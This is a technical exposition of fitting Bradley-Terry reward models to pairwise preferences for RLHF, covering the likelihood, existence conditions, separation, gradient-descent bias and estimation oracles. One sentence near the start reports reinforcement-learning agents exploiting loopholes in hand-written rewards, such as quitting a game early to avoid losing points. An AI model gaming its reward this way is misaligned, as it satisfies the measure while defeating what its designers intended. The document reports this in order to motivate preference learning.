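# Fitting rewards to pairwise preferences by maximum likelihood: the estimation oracle and its consequences

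## Pairwise preferences, the Bradley-Terry model and its likelihood

Fitting a reward function to pairwise preferences turns human choices between two alternatives into numerical scores. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of what they preferred. The usual version uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of tournaments that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one alternative beats the other. Maximum likelihood then selects, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one under which the recorded choices were most probable.

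### One comparison

A prompt x is the text a user sends to a language model, such as a request to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes two responses, y and y'. An annotator reads both and prefers y. The record of this comparison contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice. It does not include how much better y was or whether either response was good.

A policy π, such as a language model, assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. A reward function r assigns a numerical score r(x, y) to each response y to prompt x. A function class is the set of candidate reward functions that the fit searches, such as all the functions a neural network of a given design can compute with different weights.

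Reinforcement learning needs a reward function because training raises the probability of whatever scores well. Writing one by hand is hard for open-ended tasks. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a household robot, and they list systems that found loopholes in hand-written rewards, such as agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Annotators could supply scores directly, but one person's 7 may be another's 5, and either standard may drift over an afternoon. A choice between two texts does not depend on where the annotator puts the zero or how widely they space the grades. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They found that in some domains comparisons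 were easier for people to give than absolute scores, and just as useful for learning what people wanted. The average answer took three to five seconds. However, each choice carries very little information, and the size of a preference has to be inferred from many choices.

### The Bradley-Terry probability

The model assumes that y beats y' with probability

P(y beats y' | x) = s(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

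The function s is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. With a reward gap of 0, each response wins half the time. The better response wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 99.3% with a gap of 5. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of the better response's odds of winning, so each extra unit multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7.

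Agreement between annotators gives some sense of the scale of reward gaps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, reports that annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap and annotators chose independently, the better response would have to win about 84% of the time to produce that agreement rate, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. A mixture of near-ties and obvious cases could produce the same rate, so 1.6 is only a rough estimate.

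The formula implies odds for comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1. Reward gaps add, so odds multiply, and A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the model can also be derived from this multiplication rule, and collects many other derivations. In one of them, a judge perceives each alternative's quality with random noise and picks whichever seems better. Noise from a particular extreme-value distribution yields the Bradley-Terry formula, and normally distributed noise yields the older Thurstone-Mosteller model. The two models usually fit data almost equally well. None of this establishes that human choices between texts follow the multiplication rule, and there are reasons to doubt that they always do.

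### What the choices leave open

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between their rewards unchanged, so the predicted probabilities are also unchanged and no number of comparisons could reveal the addition. The amount added can vary by prompt, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) predict the same choice probabilities for any function f of the prompt alone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two such reward functions as equivalent.

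The data can therefore determine only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, we can't conclude that the first is better unless the function class constrains how rewards on the two prompts relate. Practitioners fix the free constant by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the reward so that annotators' demonstrations scored 0 on average, and Christiano and colleagues gave their rewards a mean of zero.

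The scale of the rewards, however, affects the predicted win rates, so it can be estimated from comparisons. Doubling every reward, for example, raises a predicted win rate of 73% to 88%. Rescaling the rewards after the fit, as Christiano and colleagues did by fixing their standard deviation, keeps the ordering of the responses, but the differences between rewards can no longer be read as log-odds.

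### The log-likelihood and its gradient

Write the i-th comparison as (x_i, y_i, y'_i), with the preferred response first. If the choices are independent given the rewards, the probability of the whole dataset is a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

L(r) = Σ_i log s(r(x_i, y_i) − r(x_i, y'_i)).

The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the function in the class with the largest L(r). Machine-learning code usually minimises −L(r) divided by the number of comparisons, which gives the same estimate.

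Fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of measured features of the response and θ is a list of weights. The reward gap is then θ·(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y')), so the fit is a logistic regression on differences of features. It has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must change the probability from p to 1 − p. An intercept would represent a bias towards whichever response is shown first. A neural network replaces the linear formula with a more flexible one without changing the rest of the calculation.

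To see how the data move the rewards, let θ stand for all the adjustable parameters of the reward function. The derivative of log s(z) is 1 − s(z), which equals s(−z), so the gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇L = Σ_i s(r(x_i, y'_i) − r(x_i, y_i)) · [∇r(x_i, y_i) − ∇r(x_i, y'_i)].

The bracket is the direction that raises the reward of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is the probability that the current reward function assigns to the choice the annotator did not make. It measures how unexpected the annotator's choice was, and it scales the comparison's contribution to the gradient.

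In a comparison where the current rewards are 1 for y and 0 for y', and the fit can change each reward freely, the model gives y a 73% chance of winning. If the annotator prefers y, the factor is 0.27. A gradient step of size 0.5 then raises y to 1.13 and lowers y' to −0.13, which increases the predicted win rate of y to 78%. If the annotator prefers y', the factor is 0.73. The same step size lowers y to 0.63 and raises y' to 0.37, which increases the predicted win rate of y' from 27% to 43%. The less likely label moves the rewards almost three times as far. At a gap of 5, the factors are 0.007 for the likelier label and 0.993 for the less likely one, a ratio of about 150.

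That ratio gives careless mistakes on easy pairs a large influence on the fit, because the model assigns those labels the lowest probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, because people's error rate does not fall to zero however large the gap becomes. With that change, the predicted probability is 0.05 + 0.9·s(z), and the pull of a label that contradicts a gap of 5 falls from 0.99 to about 0.11.

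The maximum-likelihood reward gap is the one at which the gradients from opposing labels cancel. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair, and 73 choose y while 27 choose y'. The gradients cancel when the predicted win rate for y is 73%, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(73/27), or about 0.99. The 27 labels for y' keep the estimated gap from growing larger. If all 100 annotators had chosen y, widening the gap would always increase the log-likelihood, though by less and less, so there would be no maximum unless something else limited the gap.

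Theorists mostly assume an estimation oracle, a procedure that returns the best function, rather than consider how to find it. Descriptions of practice are more cautious. For example, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) write in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the standard method maximises this objective "approximately".

Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats such a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of the whole set, then the best of the remainder, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing response y is proportional to e^{r(x, y)}. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

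### From chess tournaments to language models

Ernst Zermelo published the model in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929, sometimes dated 1928), roughly "The calculation of tournament results as a maximum problem of probability theory". He applied it to chess tournaments, where counting wins can mislead because some players may never meet. According to Glickman (2013), *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, the first half of the paper divides tournaments into groups of players to establish that the likelihood can be optimised, and the second half solves the optimisation numerically. Zermelo's iterative algorithm was long the standard way to fit the model, and mathematicians still study how quickly it converges, as in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026).

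Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula independently in 1952, and it is named after them. Psychologists and statisticians developed it over the following two decades. The Elo ratings of chess players use a closely related formula.

Christiano and colleagues brought the model into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They fitted a neural network to human choices between clips while a second network learned to act in ways the first scored highly. A few hundred to a few thousand comparisons per task were enough for most of the robotics and Atari tasks they tried. The InstructGPT team applied the same likelihood to text in 2022, with 33,000 prompts in the reward-model dataset. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the team split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, which strains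 the likelihood's assumption that comparisons are independent. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step prevented this.

The loss function has hardly changed since. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still presents the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response, and developers most often train it for a single pass over the data.

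### What the fitted reward is for

A reward function is a means to a policy. Training a policy on reward alone would push it towards whatever response scores highest, including strange responses unlike any that annotators saw. The usual objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy π moves from a reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it stood before this stage:

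maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation E is over prompts x and over responses y sampled from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref.

The best policy has a closed form:

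π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To verify it, substitute the definition of π_r into the objective for a single prompt. The terms rearrange into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_r. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same amount, so the constants that comparisons cannot determine do not affect the policy either.

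For any two responses, π_r multiplies their odds under π_ref by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If π_ref gives two responses equal probability and their gap is 1, the better one gets 73% of their joint probability at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 in the fitted gap also multiplies the odds by e^5, or roughly 150, so the accuracy of the fit matters much more than one might expect from the modest win rates.

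Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real language model, and developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* avoids both computing Z(x) and reinforcement learning. Solving the closed form for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x), and the last term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. One can then maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood directly over policies, with β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward.

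Guarantees for these procedures need an assumption that connects the function class to the people who made the choices. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true reward function, the one whose Bradley-Terry probabilities generated the data, or a function that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) states this assumption for linear rewards. The features φ(x, y) are known and fixed, for instance the output of a pre-trained model without its last layer, and some weight vector of bounded norm reproduces the true reward exactly.

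Realizability can fail even when people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes. If annotators prefer accurate responses but every function in the class depends only on response length, maximum likelihood will still return the function of length that best fits their choices in the dataset. A richer class makes realizability more plausible but leaves more candidate functions to distinguish using the same comparisons.

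## When the likelihood has a maximum

If A beats B in every comparison, no finite reward gap maximizes the likelihood. With 10 comparisons, the log-likelihood is −0.49 at a gap of 3, −0.067 at 5 and −0.00045 at 10, and it keeps approaching 0 as the gap grows without ever reaching it. If B had won one of the ten, the maximum-likelihood gap would be log 9, or about 2.2.

A can win every comparison even when the true gap is modest. When the gap is 2, A wins each comparison 88% of the time and wins all ten in 28% of datasets, which therefore have no finite estimate.

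### Ford's condition for a fixed list of items

Comparisons among a fixed list of m items, such as several responses to one prompt, form a directed graph, with an arrow from one item to another if the first has beaten the second at least once. If the fit chooses a separate score for each item, a finite maximiser, unique up to a constant added to all the scores, exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. L. R. Ford Jr proved this in 1957, and Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, also credit Zermelo. Ford worked with scores whose ratios are the odds. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, adapted the theorem to scores whose differences are the log-odds, as rewards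 are here.

*ChoiceRank* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) gives a short proof for a more general model of choice. For pairs, the same idea gives an explicit bound. Suppose the graph is strongly connected and there are n comparisons. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Some path of at most m − 1 arrows leads from the lowest-scoring item to the highest, and the scores rise by D along it. At least one arrow must then rise by D/(m − 1) or more, so the winner of that comparison scores at least that far below the loser. Since log s(−z) is less than −z, that comparison alone brings the log-likelihood below −D/(m − 1), and no other comparison can raise it. Equal scores give a log-likelihood of −n · log 2. Any scores with D above (m − 1) · n · log 2 are therefore worse than equal scores, so we can restrict the search to a finite range, where a continuous function has a maximum.

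The maximizing scores are unique up to an added constant because log s is strictly concave. If two sets of scores both attained the maximum but had different gaps between the items in some recorded comparison, their average would have a higher likelihood than either. The two sets must therefore have the same gap in every recorded comparison. Since a chain of comparisons links all the items, the sets can differ only by a constant added to every score.

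For the converse, suppose that no path leads from item i to item j. Let T contain i and every item the arrows reach from i, and let S contain the rest, including j. No item in T has beaten an item in S, because otherwise an arrow would lead out of T. Adding the same positive amount to every score in S leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes every observed result between the groups more probable, because S won them all. The likelihood keeps rising as that amount grows, so there is no finite maximiser. If the groups were never compared, the likelihood stays constant instead, and any maximiser is one of infinitely many.

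A cycle of three items shows how much one record can matter. Suppose that A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, B beats C in all ten of theirs, and C beats A in the only comparison between them. The arrows run from A to B to C and back to A. By symmetry the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, and we can call both g, so that

L = 20 · log s(g) + log s(−2g).

Setting the derivative to zero and writing u for e^g gives u³ − 9u² − 10 = 0, whose solution is u ≈ 9.12, or g ≈ 2.21. The fitted model gives A a 90% chance against B and C a 1.2% chance against A. The gap between A and B is finite even though B has never beaten A, because widening it would make C's win over A less probable. As a check, each item's expected number of wins at the maximum must equal its actual number, and A's is 10 × 0.901 + 0.988, or 10.0. Without C's one win, the log-likelihood is 20 · log s(g), so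 both gaps grow without limit. Removing either of the other arrows also breaks the cycle.

### Separation in logistic regression

The same thing happens in any logistic regression, including the fit of a linear reward. Let d_i be the feature difference in comparison i, preferred minus rejected, so the log-likelihood is the sum of log s(θ·d_i). Suppose some direction v satisfies v·d_i ≥ 0 for every comparison and v·d_i > 0 for at least one. Such data are called separable. From any θ, moving along v makes at least one recorded choice more probable and none less probable, so the likelihood has no finite maximiser.

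Albert and Anderson (1984) distinguished three cases. Under complete separation, some v makes every v·d_i positive, and the fitted probability of every recorded choice tends to 1. Under quasi-complete separation, no v makes all of them positive, but some v makes at least one positive and the rest zero. Otherwise the data overlap, and a finite estimate exists. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, showed how to identify the case from the arrows when every item has its own score. If there are no cycles of wins, separation is complete. If every item can reach every other, the data overlap. Otherwise, separation is quasi-complete. For example, if A wins seven of ten comparisons with B and both always beat C, then C's score falls without limit while the gap between A and B settles at log(7/3), or 0.85. Butler and Whelan recommend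 finding the comparisons with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 before running any iterative fit, because the usual reason such a fit reaches its iteration limit is that no finite estimate exists.

This happens regularly in sports leagues. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, uses the 2008 season of American professional football, in which the Detroit Lions won no games. For every pair of teams that played each other, he adds a small fraction ε of a win to each side. A unique maximiser then exists as long as a chain of games links all the teams. But the gaps between the fitted scores depend on ε. In one of his four-item examples, the ranking stays the same throughout, but the log-odds of the top item against the bottom one fall from 7.6 at ε = 0.001 to 0.7 at ε = 2.

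### How many comparisons are enough

We can check Ford's condition only after collecting the data. To predict whether it will hold, we need to know how often the items meet and how far apart their rewards are. Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, studied the case in which every pair meets equally often and the number of items grows. Let M be the odds of the best item against the worst, so that log M is the spread of the rewards. Bong and Rinaldo report that Simons and Yao assumed M to be small relative to √(m/log m), but that their argument also works when M is small relative to m/log m.

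The logarithm comes from ruling out failure for every item at once. With one comparison per pair, the best item loses to each of the other m − 1 with probability at least 1/(1 + M), so it goes undefeated with probability at most e^(−(m−1)/(1+M)). When M is much smaller than m/log m, that probability is far below 1/m, and the sum over all m items is still small. Larger groups have more comparisons against the rest and are even less likely to win them all. The spread of the rewards may therefore grow almost as fast as log m.

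Bong and Rinaldo extended this to arbitrary patterns of comparisons. Their condition weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the true probability that one side wins. An evenly matched comparison has weight 0.25 and one with a gap of 5 has weight 0.0066, so about 38 of the lopsided comparisons equal one even comparison. The weights make up the Fisher information matrix, whose second-smallest eigenvalue λ₂ is small if some group of items has few comparisons with the rest, or only lopsided ones. Their theorem bounds the probability that Ford's condition fails by 2/√m if λ₂ is at least 2 · log m/n. One inequality in the printed proof is too strong (for a single comparison with p = 0.9, it bounds a probability of 0.9 by 0.874), so the constant 2 may not be correct, but the order log m/n does not depend on it.

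With 100 items, the condition implies that every item takes part in at least 37 comparisons if its opponents are its equals, or nearly 1,400 if they are all 5 units away. This is far more cautious than necessary for equal opponents, since an item would win all 37 comparisons only about once in 137 billion attempts. It is much closer to what is needed in the lopsided case, where an item 5 units above its opponents would win all 1,400 comparisons about once in 10,000 attempts.

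If only a random fraction q of the pairs are compared, Bong and Rinaldo's condition allows M to be as large as a small multiple of mq/log m, so the limit depends mainly on the number of opponents per item, which is roughly mq. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) uses a simpler argument for the case where each pair is compared k times. The argument keeps only the pairs in which each side has won at least once. Each pair qualifies with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−ck), where the constant c depends on how lopsided the pairs can be. If the qualifying pairs connect all the items, the arrows lead from every item to every other, so the estimate exists.

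### Responses that appear only once

All of these conditions rely on items that appear in more than one comparison. A language model usually generates new text each time, so a response often appears in only one. When every response appears only once, the graph consists of isolated arrows, each from a preferred response to a rejected one, with no path back. A class that can score every response freely can then widen each gap without affecting the others, so the data are completely separable whatever the annotators chose. More comparisons of this kind do not help, because each one adds two new scores.

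The limiting fit also describes the annotators poorly. Suppose the better response wins 73% of the time in every pair. Then the worse response wins in about 27% of the records, and for those the fit widens the gap without limit in the wrong direction. Preferences of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 would both produce an infinite gap.

Splitting rankings into pairs, as in InstructGPT, does not guarantee a finite maximiser. One person's ranking without ties contains no cycles, so its pairs are completely separable. A finite maximiser needs some disagreement, such as two annotators who choose differently on the same pair.

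Comparisons can conflict through shared features even if no text recurs. If annotators prefer the longer response in one comparison and the shorter in another, no weight on length alone fits both choices perfectly. Such conflicts disappear as the class of reward functions gets richer. When the feature differences d_i are linearly independent, which is possible once there are at least as many features as comparisons, the equations θ·d_i = 1 have a solution that separates the data. More generally, suppose that a class contains a function that ranks every recorded pair correctly, and that multiplying any member by a positive number gives another member. Doubling the rewards of a function that ranks every pair correctly always raises the likelihood, so no member maximizes it. Neural reward models whose last layer can take any weights form such a class if they can fit all their training labels.

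### Gradient descent when there is no maximum

An optimisation program run on separable data still returns some function. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which one for a linear model under complete separation. After t steps of gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size, the weights are

θ(t) = θ̂ · log t + ρ(t),

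where θ̂ is the shortest weight vector that gives every recorded comparison a gap of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t. The length of θ therefore increases like log t, while its direction settles on that of θ̂. This is the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length.

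With a single comparison and a single feature that differs by 1, the gradient is approximately e^(−z) once the gap z is large. The gap therefore grows like log t after t steps of size 1, reaching about 6.9 after a thousand steps and about 13.8 after a million. With several comparisons, those with the smallest gaps have exponentially larger gradients than the others, so they determine the direction in the long run.

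Suppose there are two comparisons. In one, the preferred response is more accurate by 1 unit and equally long. In the other, it is longer by half a unit and equally accurate. The shortest weight vector that gives both comparisons a gap of 1 has weight 1 on accuracy and 2 on length. Length gets twice the weight because the responses differed less in length, not because anyone cared about it more. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes steps of size 1, the ratio of the two weights is about 1.6 after a thousand steps and still only 1.8 after a million. Between those two points, the loss, which is the negative of the log-likelihood, falls from 0.005 to 0.000005. These results match the general rates that Soudry and colleagues proved, in which the loss shrinks like 1/t and the error in the direction usually shrinks only like 1/log t.

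*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) showed that the limiting direction is the same for larger constant step sizes and that the components of θ perpendicular to it converge to finite values. This result is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, lead to other directions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that, for separable data, the meaningful object is the limiting direction. That is reasonable for a classifier, whose decisions depend only on the sign of θ·d. But the size of a reward gap also matters, because the policy obtained with a KL penalty depends on the gap divided by β. The effective strength of the penalty therefore depends partly on how long the reward was trained. In the single-comparison example, training for a million steps instead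 of a thousand roughly doubles the gaps, which has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

### Closed and bounded parameter sets

If the parameters are restricted to a non-empty, closed and bounded set, and the rewards vary continuously with the parameters, then the log-likelihood has a maximiser for every dataset, including separable ones. A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Some sequence of parameter vectors in the set has log-likelihoods that approach the supremum. Because the set is bounded, a subsequence converges, and because the set is closed, the limit belongs to it. The log-likelihood is continuous because the rewards are, so its value at the limit equals the supremum, and the limit is a maximiser. The argument does not require a linear reward or a concave likelihood, so it also covers a neural network with bounded weights.

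In the example of ten wins out of ten, allowing gaps up to and including 5 gives an estimate of 5. If only gaps strictly below 5 are allowed, the likelihood again has no maximum, because it keeps increasing as the gap approaches 5. Bounding the rewards therefore does not guarantee a maximum. For example, if the gap is 5 · tanh(θ), where tanh is a smooth increasing function that approaches 1 without reaching it, the gap stays below 5, but the likelihood keeps increasing as θ goes to infinity.

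Ranking theorists usually restrict every score to lie between −B and B, which guarantees that a maximiser exists. Bong and Rinaldo object that this requires prior knowledge of B, which they call unrealistic in many settings. The bound on the weight vector in Zhu and colleagues' linear model also guarantees existence. Neither restriction guarantees a unique maximiser, since two groups of items that were never compared with each other can still shift relative to each other within the bounds. On separable data, every maximiser lies on the boundary of the permitted set. For example, if scores are restricted to between −B and B and one of two items wins every comparison, the estimated gap is 2B whether there were ten comparisons or a thousand.

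## The estimation oracle and what it assumes

An estimation oracle takes a dataset of comparisons and returns a reward function from the class under which the recorded choices are most probable. For a class R and a dataset D with log-likelihood L_D, one call returns some r̂ in R such that

L_D(r̂) ≥ L_D(r) for every r in R.

The term "oracle" comes from complexity theory, where it means a subroutine that an algorithm may call without anyone specifying how it works. The estimation oracle must return a global maximiser of the likelihood, not just a local one, for every dataset, however strange the choices in it. The definition does not specify how long the call takes or which maximiser the oracle returns if there are several.

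Two other oracles appear in the same literature. A preference oracle is the person or model that produces the dataset by choosing between two responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy improvement oracle, which takes a reward function and a reference policy and returns π_r, the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. In an idealised version of RLHF, annotators label the pairs, the estimation oracle fits a reward to the labels, and the policy improvement oracle turns the reward into a policy.

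### Why theorists assume an oracle

The estimation oracle can be traced to *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020), which studied how an agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions while it explores. Each record in that setting contains a state, an action and the state that followed. The maximum-likelihood oracle takes a set of these records and returns the candidate model that makes the observed next states most probable. Replacing the next state with an annotator's choice and the model with a reward function gives the definition above.

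The oracle lets theorists study how much data a method needs without considering how much computation it needs. Suppose a reward function has 20 weights and each can take 1,000 values, so the class contains 10^60 functions. The amount of data that typical guarantees require grows with the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 138, but finding the best function by trying them all would take 10^60 evaluations of the likelihood.

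*FLAMBE* compares its algorithm with an earlier one, OLIVE. The number of trial runs OLIVE needs grows like 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks, but OLIVE has to enumerate the function class. FLAMBE's bound grows like 1/ε^10, so halving the error multiplies it by 1,024 instead of 4, but FLAMBE runs in polynomial time with polynomially many calls to its oracles. Agarwal and colleagues defend the oracle assumption by saying they expect people to be able to approximate the oracle reasonably well whenever optimising over the class is feasible, as with neural networks. They do not analyse approximate oracles explicitly, though they say their proof can accommodate additive errors.

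### What one call takes for granted

The oracle first assumes that a maximiser exists. In *FLAMBE* this always holds because the classes are finite, so some member has the largest likelihood. Reward classes are usually infinite, and no maximiser exists when the weights are unbounded and the data are separable. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the weights of a linear reward to a closed ball.

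Using the oracle also assumes that ties between maximisers do not matter. Ties between reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt are harmless, but other ties can affect the policy. For example, suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, nobody has compared C with either, and the class allows any scores between −2 and 2. The fitted gap between A and B is log 3, or about 1.1, but C's score has no effect on the likelihood. With A at 0, the oracle may return a score of 2 or −2 for C. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, the resulting policy chooses C 85% of the time when its score is 2 and 9% when it is −2. A theorem that allows the oracle to return any maximiser has to hold for both, so it can guarantee accuracy only for differences that the data determine.

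Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true reward, is separate from the oracle assumption, because the oracle returns the best function in the class whether or not the true reward is in it. Agarwal and colleagues state the two assumptions separately and prove that their theory needs realizability. They construct environments with M states that have all the structure the theory requires, but give the learner no class known to contain the truth. For any algorithm that collects at most M/2 trial runs, there is one such environment where, with probability at least 1/8, the algorithm's policy is at least 1/8 short of the best. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the number of states, which is infeasible when each state is an image or a text.

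The remaining assumption, that someone can find the maximiser, depends on the class.

### Linear rewards and separate scores

When the reward is linear in fixed features, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights θ. Any local maximum is therefore global, so a local search algorithm cannot get stuck at a suboptimal one.

Newton's method climbs by fitting a quadratic function to the log-likelihood at the current weights and jumping to its peak. With d_i again standing for the feature difference in comparison i, preferred minus rejected, each step is

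θ ← θ + H⁻¹g, where g = Σ_i (1 − s(θ·d_i)) d_i and H = Σ_i s(θ·d_i)(1 − s(θ·d_i)) d_i d_iᵀ.

The vector g is the gradient and the matrix H measures the curvature. For the pair of responses where 73 of 100 annotators chose y, a starting gap of 0 gives a gradient of 73 − 50 = 23 and a curvature of 25, so the first step goes to 0.92. The second goes to 0.9934 and the third to 0.99462, which matches the exact answer, log(73/27), to five decimal places. From a starting gap of 5, the curvature is only 0.66, so the first step overshoots to −34.6, and the second lands even further from the answer. Programs therefore shorten any step that does not raise the likelihood enough. Each step also requires solving a system with as many equations as there are weights, which is routine for a few thousand weights but impossible for billions.

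Gradient descent does not use the matrix, and *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that the method's error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps when rewards are linear with bounded weights.

If every item has its own score, there is a simpler method. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes are a large modern case. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Let w_i = e^(r_i) be the strength of item i, a_ij the number of times i beat j, and n_ij the number of times they met. Zermelo's iteration is

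w_i ← Σ_j a_ij / Σ_j [n_ij/(w_i + w_j)].

Each iteration multiplies each item's strength by its actual wins divided by the wins the current model predicts, so if an item has won more often than predicted, its strength increases. If Ford's condition holds, the iteration converges to the maximiser from any positive starting strengths, and the likelihood rises along the way.

It can be slow, however. Mark Newman proposed a family of variants with a parameter α, in which α = 1 gives Zermelo's iteration. With α = 0, the update is

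w_i ← Σ_j [a_ij w_j/(w_i + w_j)] / Σ_j [a_ji/(w_i + w_j)].

For the earlier cycle of wins among A, B and C, the maximum-likelihood odds of A against B are 9.12. Starting from equal strengths, four passes of Zermelo's iteration give odds of 4.8, while four passes of Newman's update give 9.12 if each new strength is used in computing the next.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, from July 2026, shows that updating the items in turn always converges once the strengths are near the maximiser, but updating them all at once can fail to converge when α is below 1. This can happen with only two items. If A has won 73 of 100 comparisons with B and both strengths are updated at once with α = 0, the gap between them alternates forever between 0 and 1.99, although the correct value is 0.99. In the three-item cycle, updating all the items at once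 multiplies a small error by about 1.7 on each pass.

The same analysis proves that α = 0 is the fastest choice in the family when comparisons run only between two groups, such as students and exam questions, win counts equal their expected values, and the algorithm updates one whole group before the other. For general comparison graphs, it gives only bounds on the speed. These problems can still be solved to any required accuracy, so the oracle is a mild idealisation for linear rewards and separate scores.

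### Neural networks

A neural reward model has no such guarantee, because its log-likelihood is not concave in the weights. In a network with one hidden unit, r = v · tanh(w·φ), reversing the signs of v and w leaves every reward unchanged, so both settings have the same likelihood. Halfway between them, all the weights are zero and every response gets the same reward. If the log-likelihood were concave, it would be at least as high at this midpoint as at the two settings, but it is lower whenever those settings fit the preferences better than equal rewards do. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, so gradient descent started there would never move.

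Sun and colleagues call it "unrealistic to assume we can find an NN that actually attends the global minimum" of the loss. They account separately for the optimisation gap, which is the difference between the fitted network's loss and the lowest loss any network in the class can achieve. Their error bound holds only if this gap shrinks quickly enough as the amount of data grows.

We often cannot measure the gap. If training stops at an average loss of 0.55, the best network in the class might achieve 0.54 or 0.30, and we cannot tell which from the loss alone. We can bound the gap if the network is large enough to fit nearly every recorded choice. The loss cannot fall below zero, so a training loss of 0.01 proves that the gap is at most 0.01. But if a network ranks every recorded pair correctly and its last layer can take any weights, its class has no maximiser. A very wide network can therefore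 make the oracle easy to approximate when the function it should return does not exist.

For some classes of reward functions, there is probably no fast algorithm for maximising the likelihood. Suppose each topic has a hidden sign, plus or minus. A response that combines two topics scores 1 if their signs differ and −1 if they agree, and a refusal scores 0. The class contains one reward function for every assignment of signs. For each topic pair on a list, annotators compared a response with a refusal and preferred the response. A pair with different signs then contributes log s(1) = −0.31 to the log-likelihood, and a pair with equal signs contributes log s(−1) = −1.31. To maximise the total, we must split the topics into two groups so that as many of the listed pairs as possible have one topic in each. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for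 it would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one.

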